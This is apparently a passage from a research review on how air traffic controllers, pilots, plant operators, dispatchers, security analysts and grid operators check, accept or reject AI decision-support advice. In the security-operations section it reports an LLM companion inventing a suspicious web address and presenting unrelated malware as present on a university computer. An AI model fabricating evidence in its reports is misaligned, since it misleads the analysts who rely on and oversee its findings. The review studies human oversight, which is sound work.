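Designers often hope that operators will accept more advice from a system that explains its reasoning. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested this with 21 people. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, along with former controllers now working in research or training. Ten were students about to start work in a control centre.

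An algorithm resolved conflicts by generating many sets of routes, keeping mostly the best and repeatedly modifying them. The researchers presented its solutions in three ways. The plain version drew the new routes, listed the instructions to give each aircraft and showed the smallest distance between aircraft. A heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last moment when acting would still work. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for up to a minute and then drew the solution they wanted.

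All 11 experts preferred the plain version, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six students also preferred it, while three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. Experts agreed with the algorithm's solutions less often than students did. The plain version resembled tools that controllers already use, so familiarity may account for some of its appeal.

The experts' preference makes sense if the explanations took longer to read than they were worth. The heat map came from the same search as the solution, so it took time to read but gave no independent evidence for checking the solution. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured what people liked and said they understood, not whether they could tell a good solution from a bad one.

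Some of the disagreement was about method. Experienced controllers said they often move several aircraft slightly so that no single flight bears the whole delay, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. Experts compared its solution with their own, which they assumed was better unless shown otherwise. Students weighed the two equally, and some began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm's was different. Another reason to refuse an unfamiliar plan, one participant said, is that it might be hard to recover quickly if something went wrong. This concern is reasonable even when the plan is sound, because a controller who understands a plan less well may take longer to repair it, which increases C, the loss if it fails.

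Operators with more time may not want explanations either. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes simulations with operational staff from Spain's air navigation service. Some were flow managers, who work a day ahead to prevent any sector of airspace from receiving more traffic than it can handle. The flow managers thought detailed explanations would help with training and certification but said they wouldn't consult them during operations. They already trust CASA, an algorithm that allocates delays to flights, because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

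The flow managers struggled most with having to accept or reject each of the prototype's solutions as a whole. Some solutions relieved several overloaded sectors at once, and a manager who objected to one part could not implement the rest. Grid operators face a similar problem with sets of switching actions.

### Pilots choosing where to land

Most of the advice in the controller studies was sound, but *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) included a recommendation with a hidden flaw. The participants were 32 professional pilots (two captains and 30 first officers) from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Pilots choosing an alternative airport in an emergency face problems similar to those of control room operators. They have to compare several options, often in a hurry, and the software lacks some of the information they have.

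The researchers built four versions of an assistant and gave each version to eight pilots. The baseline was a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. The researchers call this continuous support. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations. Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in a flight simulator.

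In the scenario with the flaw, Hamburg airport closed because of a power failure. The assistant's top recommendation was Hanover, a plausible choice that the airline also favoured. But many other aircraft would also divert there, and the assistant didn't take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what the table showed.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
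|---|---|
| Baseline table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

If recommendations had no effect, a gap as large as one pilot versus six would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This is evidence of automation bias in professionals. Two pilots who received recommendations did think of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

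Continuous support did not eliminate the problem. The assistant highlighted slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots who considered them harmless still found the colour hard to ignore. Decision-support displays can therefore push operators towards an answer without recommending one. With eight pilots per version, the differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment can't show that continuous support is safer than recommendations.

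In another scenario, the acceptance rate may reveal little about the AI's influence. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the assistant recommended Casablanca. Four pilots who had helped to design the scenarios said they would prefer Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected some rejections. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Everyone who received the recommendation followed it, but nearly all of them would probably have chosen Casablanca without it.

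Decision times help to explain when advice is useful. After an engine failure in the remaining scenario, pilots with any of the AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. In the heart attack scenario, recommendations alone did not clearly save time. Pilots who had both recommendations and continuous support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that continuous support had helped pilots to prepare a plan before the emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed it, while the others had to start checking when the recommendation appeared. If so, an operator's preparation can reduce the work of checking as much as the design of the recommendation can.

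In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most valuable feature was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline provided. Seventeen wanted to know what the system's figures included, such as whether the flying time to an airport covered the approach. Far fewer asked why the system had made a particular recommendation. Knowing what a figure covers helps a pilot identify what still needs checking.

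### An AI aid in a chemical plant

Controllers and pilots can often judge a plan from positions, distances and weather, but an operator in a process plant may have to work out which of many connected parts has failed while alarms keep sounding. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, so few were actual operators. The analysis covers 87 of them.

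The researchers divided participants into four groups, each with one more form of support than the last. The first group had paper procedures and an unfiltered list of alarms. The second had paper procedures and a system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the same filter and digital procedures. The fourth also had an AI aid, which detected faults early, predicted their consequences and gave a shortened procedure suited to the current state of the plant.

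All participants faced three faults. The first two affected the pressure in a methanol tank. The third and hardest was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. They had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant could repair the cooling system.

| Change in support | Effect in the two easier scenarios | Effect in the hardest scenario |
|---|---|---|
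| Alarm filter added | Fewer alarms in one, no clear effect in the other | Fewer people let the reactor get too hot |
| Digital procedures instead of paper | Faster response in one, more even performance in the other | No clear improvement |
| AI aid added | Faster recovery and better overall performance in both | No clear improvement in outcomes |

The AI aid therefore helped most when the task was easier. In the hardest scenario, its users acknowledged more alarms than people with digital procedures alone, but they did not control the reactor significantly better. With 21 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The aid may also have been less able to help because nobody in the control room could repair the cooling system. Still, the filter produced a detectable improvement in the same scenario with groups of similar size. Reducing the number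 of alarms may help an overloaded operator more than adding advice.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 participants on the same simulated plant, comparing people with and without the AI aid. The aid improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers warn that it may also lead to over-reliance and a poorer grasp of what the plant is doing. Their evidence for the poorer grasp is unclear, since they report in the abstract that situational awareness improved. The two papers share several researchers and a simulator, so they are not fully independent evidence.

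Neither comparison shows how the AI aid achieved its benefits. Participants may have checked its instructions against the plant's readings or just followed them. Either would produce a fast recovery when the instructions are right, so only an incorrect instruction would reveal the difference.

### Acceptance and safety

A system that operators accept more often is not necessarily safer. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are sound and five are dangerous. Operators using one display accept 86 of the sound recommendations and four of the dangerous ones. Operators using another display accept 71 sound recommendations and one dangerous one. The first display has a higher acceptance rate, 90% compared with 72%, but operators using it accept four times as many dangerous recommendations.

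MUFASA could not have detected this problem because all of its advice was safe, so a controller who accepted everything without looking would have seemed ideal. Rejecting or changing the advice did not necessarily reduce safety either. In MAHALO's second Swedish scenario, the optimised advice aimed for a gap of 10.5 miles, and controllers reduced it. Even a reduction of 3.24 miles, the median among those whose margins differed most, would leave about 7 miles, which is above the minimum of 5. These controllers gave up some of the system's margin, but they may have spared an aircraft an unnecessary detour.

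The experiment with pilots provides better evidence about safety because one recommendation had a serious flaw. However, the researchers measured whether pilots considered the traffic, not whether a flight came to harm. The plant experiments measured physical outcomes, such as reactor overheating, but not whether people accepted or checked individual instructions.

None of these experiments fully tests the claim that easier checking improves decisions. A full test would give professional operators both sound and flawed advice, with a usable way to check it in only some cases. MUFASA and MAHALO covered only sound advice, and operators' preferred methods and margins clearly mattered there. The pilot experiment shows that experts can follow flawed advice when the system lacks a relevant fact, but it didn't vary whether they could check for that fact.

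Conditions in the simulators also affected how willing people were to reject advice. In MUFASA, controllers could not change an aircraft's altitude, and time ran at four times its normal speed. Nobody faced an inquiry over a bad decision, so the experiments reveal little about how fear of blame affects decisions. Rejecting advice was unusually easy because the researchers had encouraged controllers to find their own solutions. The rejection rate of about 25% is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a working control room. The difference between controllers' responses to their own and their colleagues' solutions is more informative, because controllers saw both under the same conditions.

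## A randomised trial and records of use in live centres

People in a simulator know that no patient or power line is at risk. Evidence from working operations centres avoids this problem, but it is scarce, and most of it records only how often staff used a tool. Stronger evidence comes from emergency dispatch, where researchers in Copenhagen and central Sweden randomly determined whether dispatchers saw a computer's advice about real patients.

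### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops (cardiac arrest), a dispatcher who recognises it can talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR) until an ambulance arrives. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, patients are unlikely to survive after 15 minutes without CPR. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help Copenhagen's dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests, and sooner, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in handling emergency calls.

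The software analysed the words spoken in each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen, without an explanation. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they acted on it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. For 5,242 of the flagged calls, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert or the software only logged it. The researchers looked up each patient in Denmark's cardiac arrest registry. They excluded false alerts, repeat calls and cases in which someone had started CPR before calling, which left 654 arrests.

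| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls in which dispatchers gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers who saw the alert were no faster.

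### The price of obeying every alert

Across all the calls it analysed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It also flagged 2.6% of the calls that were about something else, while dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in only 0.4%. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls concerned an arrest, so most alerts were false:

True alerts: 85.0% of 1,110 ≈ 944

False alerts: 2.6% of 167,939 ≈ 4,366

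Positive predictive value: 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

For half of its alerts to be right, the software could have flagged only about 0.56% of the other calls.

If dispatchers had seen and obeyed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, the 22 they missed when the alert was shown and the 32 they missed when it was hidden. The trial also produced 4,283 false alerts. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to 2,764 of these cases anyway, which suggests that many of the patients seemed seriously ill. Obeying the other 1,519 false alerts would have raised emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised.

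When a dispatcher was inclined to disagree with an alert, the alert was therefore right much less often than 17.8% of the time. Obeying every alert would have changed the decision in roughly 1,573 cases (54 missed arrests and 1,519 false alerts), and the alert was right in only 3.4% of them. This calculation is approximate because it treats recognising an arrest and sending a full response as the same decision. In the basic model, obeying such alerts without checking them is worthwhile only if recognising one more arrest justifies more than 28 unnecessary responses.

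Obeying the alerts might be worthwhile, since a patient can die if an arrest goes unrecognised. Dispatchers would also have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average. But a physician-staffed vehicle sent to a false alarm is unavailable to other patients, so the harm depends on how many vehicles are free. The average of 28 also doesn't reflect that a dispatcher can often tell more from the call than from the alert alone.

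### Did dispatchers ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not training them more. The timings seem to support this conclusion. Dispatchers took 20 seconds to recognise an arrest after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so they did not act as soon as they saw the alert.

However, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, so in most cases they came to agree with it. Without alerts, they recognised 90.5%, which left little room for improvement. The 90.5% is much higher than their overall rate of 77.5% because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) reports that the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, so the arrests the software detected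 were probably easier to recognise.

Dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the group with visible alerts if they had missed them at the same rate as in the group with hidden alerts. They missed 22, so the alerts helped them recognise an estimated eight more arrests, though the true number could be zero. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, slightly more than was possible even if dispatchers had missed no arrests. If the alerts had prevented half of the misses, the trial would still have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The result for recognition is therefore weak evidence that dispatchers ignored the alerts.

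Dispatchers could have acted up to 20 seconds sooner, so high recognition doesn't explain why the alerts didn't make them faster. A likely reason is that they kept questioning the caller. Asking whether the patient is awake and breathing normally is a sensible way to check an alert when more than four in five are false. A dispatcher who finished the usual questions after an alert would take about as long as one who never saw it.

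The timings don't show whether a dispatcher was checking an alert or had dismissed it. Recordings of the calls might help, because they would show whether dispatchers asked about breathing sooner after a visible alert than after a hidden one. Checking also doesn't explain the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert. In those calls, the software detected something in the conversation that the dispatcher didn't, so any check the dispatcher made must have failed.

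Hildt argues that because the software did not explain its alerts, dispatchers had no way to tell whether an alert was right. This overlooks the questions they could ask, although seeing the suspicious phrases in the alert might have helped them choose the next one. Hildt also mentions the false alerts as a possible cause of the dispatchers' responses, and notes that no empirical study has investigated why they responded as they did.

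The trial may also have weakened the alerts' effect. The software was unavailable for a quarter of all calls and hid half of the alerts that entered the trial, so dispatchers had less chance to learn when to rely on it. They could also have applied what they learned from visible alerts to other calls, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

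The later Swedish trial produced a different result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which several patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had assessed as needing an ambulance, but not urgently. The trial ran in Uppsala from 2021 to 2024, and a second centre in Västmanland joined for the last six months.

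When an ambulance became available, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model was confident and in orange if it was less confident. In the other half, the system calculated the risks but didn't show them. In both halves, the dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and then decided.

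The researchers judged each decision by whether the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be most ill. They measured how ill patients were with the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature, and counted decisions as correct when scores tied. Dispatchers who saw the advice were right in 68.3% of 660 cases, compared with 62.5% of 585 cases for those who didn't. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time.

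The improvement is uncertain (P = .047). Spangler and colleagues had to estimate some missing vital signs statistically, and they warn that repeating this step with different random numbers can make the result lose significance. They also ended the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 cases.

There is much less doubt that the advice influenced decisions. Dispatchers chose the patient whom the model ranked highest in 80.9% of cases when they saw the ranking, and in 54.0% when they didn't. If seeing the ranking never led dispatchers away from the top-ranked patient, it changed the decision in nearly three in five of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen another patient.

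The dispatchers also seem to have wanted the advice. In 350 cases, they ran a comparison and then repeated it with at least one of the same patients before sending an ambulance. The system had hidden the advice in 200 of the first attempts, more than chance would explain, so some dispatchers may have tried again hoping to see it. This is evidence against a general aversion to algorithms, at least in these two centres.

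Unusually, the trial makes it possible to check whether rejecting the advice improved decisions. Following the model every time would have been right in 72.2% of the cases with advice, 3.9 percentage points more than dispatchers achieved. They overrode the model in 19.1% of cases, or about 126 times, and the whole difference must come from those cases. Some overrides were surely justified, but on average the dispatchers' own choice was right about 20 percentage points less often than the advice they rejected. However, "right" here is judged by an early warning score, which doesn't capture everything that makes a patient urgent, and the dispatchers or nurses may have had good reasons that it left out.

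The colour signalling the model's confidence had almost no effect on whether dispatchers followed its recommendations. They followed 81.7% of the confident recommendations and 80.3% of the less confident ones, although 78.5% of the confident ones were right, compared with 67.4% of the others. Following both about equally often probably did little harm, because even the less confident recommendations were right more often than dispatchers typically were without advice.

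Showing dispatchers the advice cut the median time between comparing the patients and sending the ambulance from 202 seconds to 96. Faster agreement or shorter conversations with the nurses may explain this. Those conversations were the dispatchers' main check, so some of the time saved could have come from checking less. Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in compliance over the trial. They estimated that the odds of following the advice fell by about 2% a month, which, if real, would more than halve the odds over nearly four years.

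Spangler and colleagues take both trials as showing a need to build trust in such tools. Differences between the tasks may matter more. In Sweden, the dispatcher had to send the ambulance to someone anyway, so following the advice used no extra resources. Wrong advice was about as harmful as the dispatcher's own mistakes, which were common. Asking more questions couldn't easily settle which of two moderately ill patients would turn out to be sicker. In Copenhagen, obeying a false alert could tie up an extra crew, dispatchers were already good at recognising the arrests in the trial, and a few questions could often settle whether an alert was right. The basic model predicts more unchecked acceptance under the Swedish conditions, but the trials differed in too many ways to confirm this.

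### Models for recognising strokes

Other dispatch tools are at an earlier stage. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest or starting the emergency response. *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* describes a Danish model that raised the share of strokes identified from 52.7% to 63.0% and the positive predictive value from 17.1% to 24.9%. These figures come from past calls, so they don't show how dispatchers would respond to the model's alerts.

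*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a Norwegian model that combines the call with the patient's medical history. On past calls to the Bergen centre, the model detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6% of other calls. It detected nine of 14 strokes that operators had missed. Strokes accounted for 23% of the test calls, so about 54% of the calls that the model flagged as strokes were strokes.

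Strokes are much rarer in practice. The Bergen centre receives about 56,000 emergency calls a year. Over two years, it was the first to assess 831 of the stroke patients studied, which is roughly 0.7% of its calls in that time. If the model performed equally well on all calls, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. Iversen and colleagues haven't yet tuned the alert threshold, and a higher one would reduce false alarms but miss more strokes. At the present threshold, dispatchers would have good reason to disregard most of the model's alerts.

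### An AI companion for security analysts

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computer networks for intrusions. Its analysts investigate automated alerts, most of which are harmless, and close each case (a "ticket") with a report. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI companion built for the centre at a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts for 14 months.

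The companion, which uses a large language model, searches the same logs and databases an analyst would, then drafts a report with evidence, a finding and a recommended action. It can't change anything on the network, and an analyst decides what to file. During the last four months of the fieldwork, experienced analysts could choose to use the companion. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets, 100 of which came from three analysts.

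Analysts kept all or part of the companion's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), but kept its recommendation in 74 (69%) and agreed with its finding in 72. They used the companion's research more often than they accepted its judgement, a difference that a single usage rate would not show.

| Companion's finding | Tickets | Recommendation struck out |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 (60%) |
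| Malicious | 30 | 10 (33%) |

Even the 69% figure overstates the companion's performance, because 38 of the tickets reported benign findings, which called for no action and so gave analysts nothing to strike out. Analysts struck out the recommendation in 34 of the other 70 tickets, or nearly half. Two of these rejections were uncontroversial because the account was already disabled or the suspicious traffic already blocked.

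Local knowledge explains many of the others. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain tickets as benign, and 15 of those involved the same type of connection, which can hide an intruder's traffic. At a university, students often set up such connections on their own devices. The companion identified each one as unusual but had no data showing that they were common and harmless on this network.

Analysts never added an action that the companion hadn't recommended, or made one more drastic. This could mean that the companion was too cautious, or that busy analysts were too quick to dismiss threats. Banstola and colleagues didn't have anyone independently reinvestigate the tickets, so we can't tell from the records which explanation is right. The companion classified seven tickets as malicious that the analyst classified as benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the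 companion and the other six matters of judgement.

### Screenshots as a way to check

The companion's first version reported its findings from each database as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each database's page. The screenshots showed that the results were real, because the language model could write false text about a search but couldn't produce an image.

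Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the more than four weeks before this change. In the last four weeks of the records, they used it on 47.9% of all tickets. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change. Banstola and colleagues conclude that easy verification was the key to adoption.

This is among the most direct evidence from a working centre that easier checking increases use, but the increase could have other causes. Analysts always attached screenshots to their reports, even when they worked without the companion, so the new version also saved them a tedious task. Use may also have risen because analysts learned to write their own standing instructions for the companion and the researchers revised the default layout of its reports. There was no comparison group, and the people who judged the companion's success had also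 built it.

A screenshot can prove that a search result is real, but not that it is relevant to the alert. In the clear error, a link in the alert's background notes led to a known piece of malware. The companion searched for the malware and reported it as though it were on the university's computer, although nothing connected the two. In another ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst found this out by asking where the address had come from.

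Checking must also take less effort than the work it replaces. One of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes with the companion, having estimated 10–20 minutes without it. Another took a median of 7.6 minutes, having estimated about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was within that analyst's estimate for complex tickets but well above the eight minutes estimated for routine ones. The comparison relies on the analysts' memory, and they chose which tickets to give the companion, so the researchers' estimate that it saved 30–50% of their time is tentative.

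### How operators inspect GridOptions' schedules

Viebahn and colleagues designed GridOptions, TenneT's tool for planning the next day's switching, to offer several schedules with different trade-offs. One schedule might relieve a line almost completely but require changes at several substations, while another might leave one hour slightly overloaded but need only two changes in the morning. To keep the options varied, the software groups schedules by the substations they affect and picks a few from each group.

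*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) records how operators work through these options. An operator first chooses the day and the forecast, then looks at the default schedule, in which every busbar coupler stays closed. A summary table gives the highest load in each period, with the grid intact and after the worst single failure, and marks high loads in yellow or red. If there is a problem, the operator opens a detailed table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.

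The operator then adds the alternative schedules to the summary table and compares their loads, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. The operator picks a promising schedule, opens the same detailed table for it and inspects individual lines. Finally, the operator opens a drawing of each substation that shows the exact switches to change. Operators sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the switching actions.

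The operator thus checks a proposed solution in the same way as the original problem, in a familiar format. The loads in the tables come from the simulator TenneT uses daily, not from the faster approximation the optimiser uses to search. The check can therefore catch errors in the approximation but not in the forecast, which both calculations use.

Viebahn and colleagues classify GridOptions as evaluative AI, the design that offers evidence for and against several options. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part in their evaluation. They all completed 11 small tasks in the control room, and four needed no help. Their average score for trust in AI was 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. Ratings of workload and usability were excellent but came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they had done especially well.

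These results show that operators can navigate the tool, but not how often they adopt its schedules or whether they would notice a bad one, because the evaluation included no poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that operators might behave differently under stress. Two of the five researchers work for TenneT, and Viebahn also helped to develop the tool.

The same checks may not suit decisions closer to real time. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on sessions in which TenneT's operators thought aloud as they worked. Operators planning a day ahead have time to compare options but face uncertain forecasts, whereas during an overload they know what the problem is but have little time. For overloads, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator first give the optimiser a region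 to consider and a five-minute limit. The operator would then check a narrower result that starts from their own idea. Koster and colleagues haven't yet tested this proposal in operation.

### When advice takes longer to read than the problem takes to solve

The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), an early American prototype, shows how badly the effort of checking can go wrong. It recommends how to prevent overloads and voltage problems that would follow the loss of a line or transformer. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in a simulated control room to see whether the tool was ready for operators. The only participant was a power systems research engineer with experience of real-time operation, according to *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*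 (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022).

The engineer solved seven problems both with and without ACAT, and said that interpreting its advice took longer than carrying out a solution unaided. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, whereas operators know substations by name, so every recommendation needed translating. It also recommended cutting off customers' electricity too often. Operators treat this as a last resort, and the engineer solved every problem without doing so, so rejecting that advice was good judgement.

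Other advice may have been better than the engineer thought. In one problem, the engineer's solution with ACAT required about half as much change to the grid, by the researchers' measure, as the solution without it. With ACAT, the engineer ran more checks and took 918 seconds instead of 468, and still trusted it less than the operating manual. But the attempt with ACAT was the engineer's second at the same problem, so familiarity could explain the better solution. Because the study had only one participant, it can reveal faults in a design but not how often operators would reject its advice.

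### Swissgrid removes the approval step

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, had an advisory tool that operators weren't using, so it let the tool act instead of only advising. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. When they don't, Swissgrid activates control energy, which power producers and large consumers provide by changing their output or demand. The tool, called the Optimizer, forecasts how much control energy the grid will need and selects the cheapest offers.

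*Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner's article for Swissgrid's own website, describes how operators responded to the first version, which only gave advice. They asked why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done for decades. They hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help, and usage rose. Between January and May 2025, the company introduced a version that activates control energy automatically. Operators now monitor the grid and regularly review the results instead of approving each decision.

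The interns' effect suggests that effort was a large part of the problem, since extra help wouldn't have persuaded operators who objected to the method itself. It also shows that a usage rate can rise without any change in what operators think of the advice. Once the system acts by itself, usage is 100% by design, so the rate doesn't measure trust or acceptance.

Automatic activation saves operators the effort of checking each recommendation. Because they no longer approve activations, their most likely error becomes failing to notice a bad one, as busy people did in the early experiments on complacency. Reviewing results afterwards can reveal a pattern of expensive choices but can't undo them. Steiner gives no figures for errors, savings or operators' interventions, so the article can't show whether the grid is run better than before.

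### Finding out whether rejected advice was right

We can't tell from these usage rates whether the rejected advice was right without finding out what was true in those cases. This was possible in Sweden because ambulance crews or hospitals eventually measured most patients' vital signs, regardless of which patient got the first ambulance. In Copenhagen, researchers used the national registry to identify the arrests that dispatchers had missed. Banstola and colleagues suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the security tickets, which would at least show how often a second expert agreed with the companion.

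Grid companies have a cheaper option, because they can calculate what a rejected switching schedule would have done. Viebahn and colleagues propose re-evaluating GridOptions' schedules with measurements from the day, mainly because the forecasts are often flawed. The same calculation could score the schedules that operators rejected. It wouldn't account for a repair crew at the substation, for example, so a schedule rejected for that reason could still score well. Companies would therefore also need to record operators' reasons.

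## Ethnography, interviews and surveys of operators

Records of use show what operators did with a recommendation, but rarely why. So some researchers have watched operators at work or asked them what they think of their tools.

### How air traffic controllers check their tools

Procter and Rouncefield (2026, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed them about their work. The tools there give less advice than the systems in the simulator experiments. Air traffic control tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do about them (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*).

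Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues when a tool tends to be wrong. They also draw on their understanding of how it works. For example, the conflict detector calculates from the instructions controllers have already given, so a controller can guess that a warning will disappear once they give the next instruction they have planned. When in doubt, controllers compare one tool with another. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

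Controllers can check a particular warning by comparing two tools, but knowing where a tool tends to fail only helps them decide which warnings to check.

An earlier report from the same research, Procter and Rouncefield's *Trustworthy AI* (2025), draws on discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers. One said that a tool flagged many possible conflicts whenever the controller wanted an aircraft to climb, and that "at least half" were never conflicts. Controllers had to become good at weeding out the false ones. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" but had learned to be careful in situations where it had misled them before. Neither described giving up on the tool. The students in the alarm experiments behaved similarly when they could check their alarms and half were false.

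Controllers who share a shift pattern work in teams called watches and give each other tips about tools. Different watches use the same tools in different ways, so one watch's acceptance rate may not predict another's well, even in the same room.

The Dutch grid operators whom Koster observed also compared sources. If a forecast showed a line overloading later in the day, they might check expected electricity prices, because producers tend to cut output when generating would cost them money. The load forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain the problems they predicted, so operators had to work out the reasons themselves. This took a lot of time and attention, and they did it when their workload allowed.

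### Trust in colleagues, institutions and technology

Procter and Rouncefield distinguish three kinds of trust. One is trust in colleagues, which grows as people work together. A controller working with a familiar and experienced colleague may use shortcuts and unspoken agreements about how an aircraft will pass from one sector of airspace to the next. The controller works more formally and makes their intentions explicit when the colleague is a stranger or newly qualified.

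Controllers can work with a stranger only because they trust the institution's training and licensing that qualified that person. In the UK, a controller must qualify separately for each sector (called validation) and then control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep that qualification.

Trust in technology is more conditional, and rests largely on the experience and habits of checking described above.

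Procter and Rouncefield's account suggests a difference between a new colleague and an AI agent, though they don't make the comparison themselves. A controller who joins a watch has already handled that sector's traffic in front of instructors who could have failed them. A new AI agent has no such record, and nobody on the watch has worked with it. Its developer may have published an accuracy figure, but controllers would still have to find out for themselves where it fails. They could reasonably start by checking or rejecting most of its recommendations.

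### Marking AI agents like trainees

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has started to build such a record for two experimental agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from expert interviews, instructors' comments and training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and altitudes, and keeps adjusting these to find safe, efficient plans.

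Carvell and colleagues tested both agents with exercises from the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainees. Instructors watched each agent control traffic in three half-hour simulations and wrote reports. A certified assessor used these reports to decide the final grades.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
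| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor recorded no loss of separation in the comments on either one. NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. In the comments on Hawk, the assessor listed six failures to do this and one unsafe instruction.

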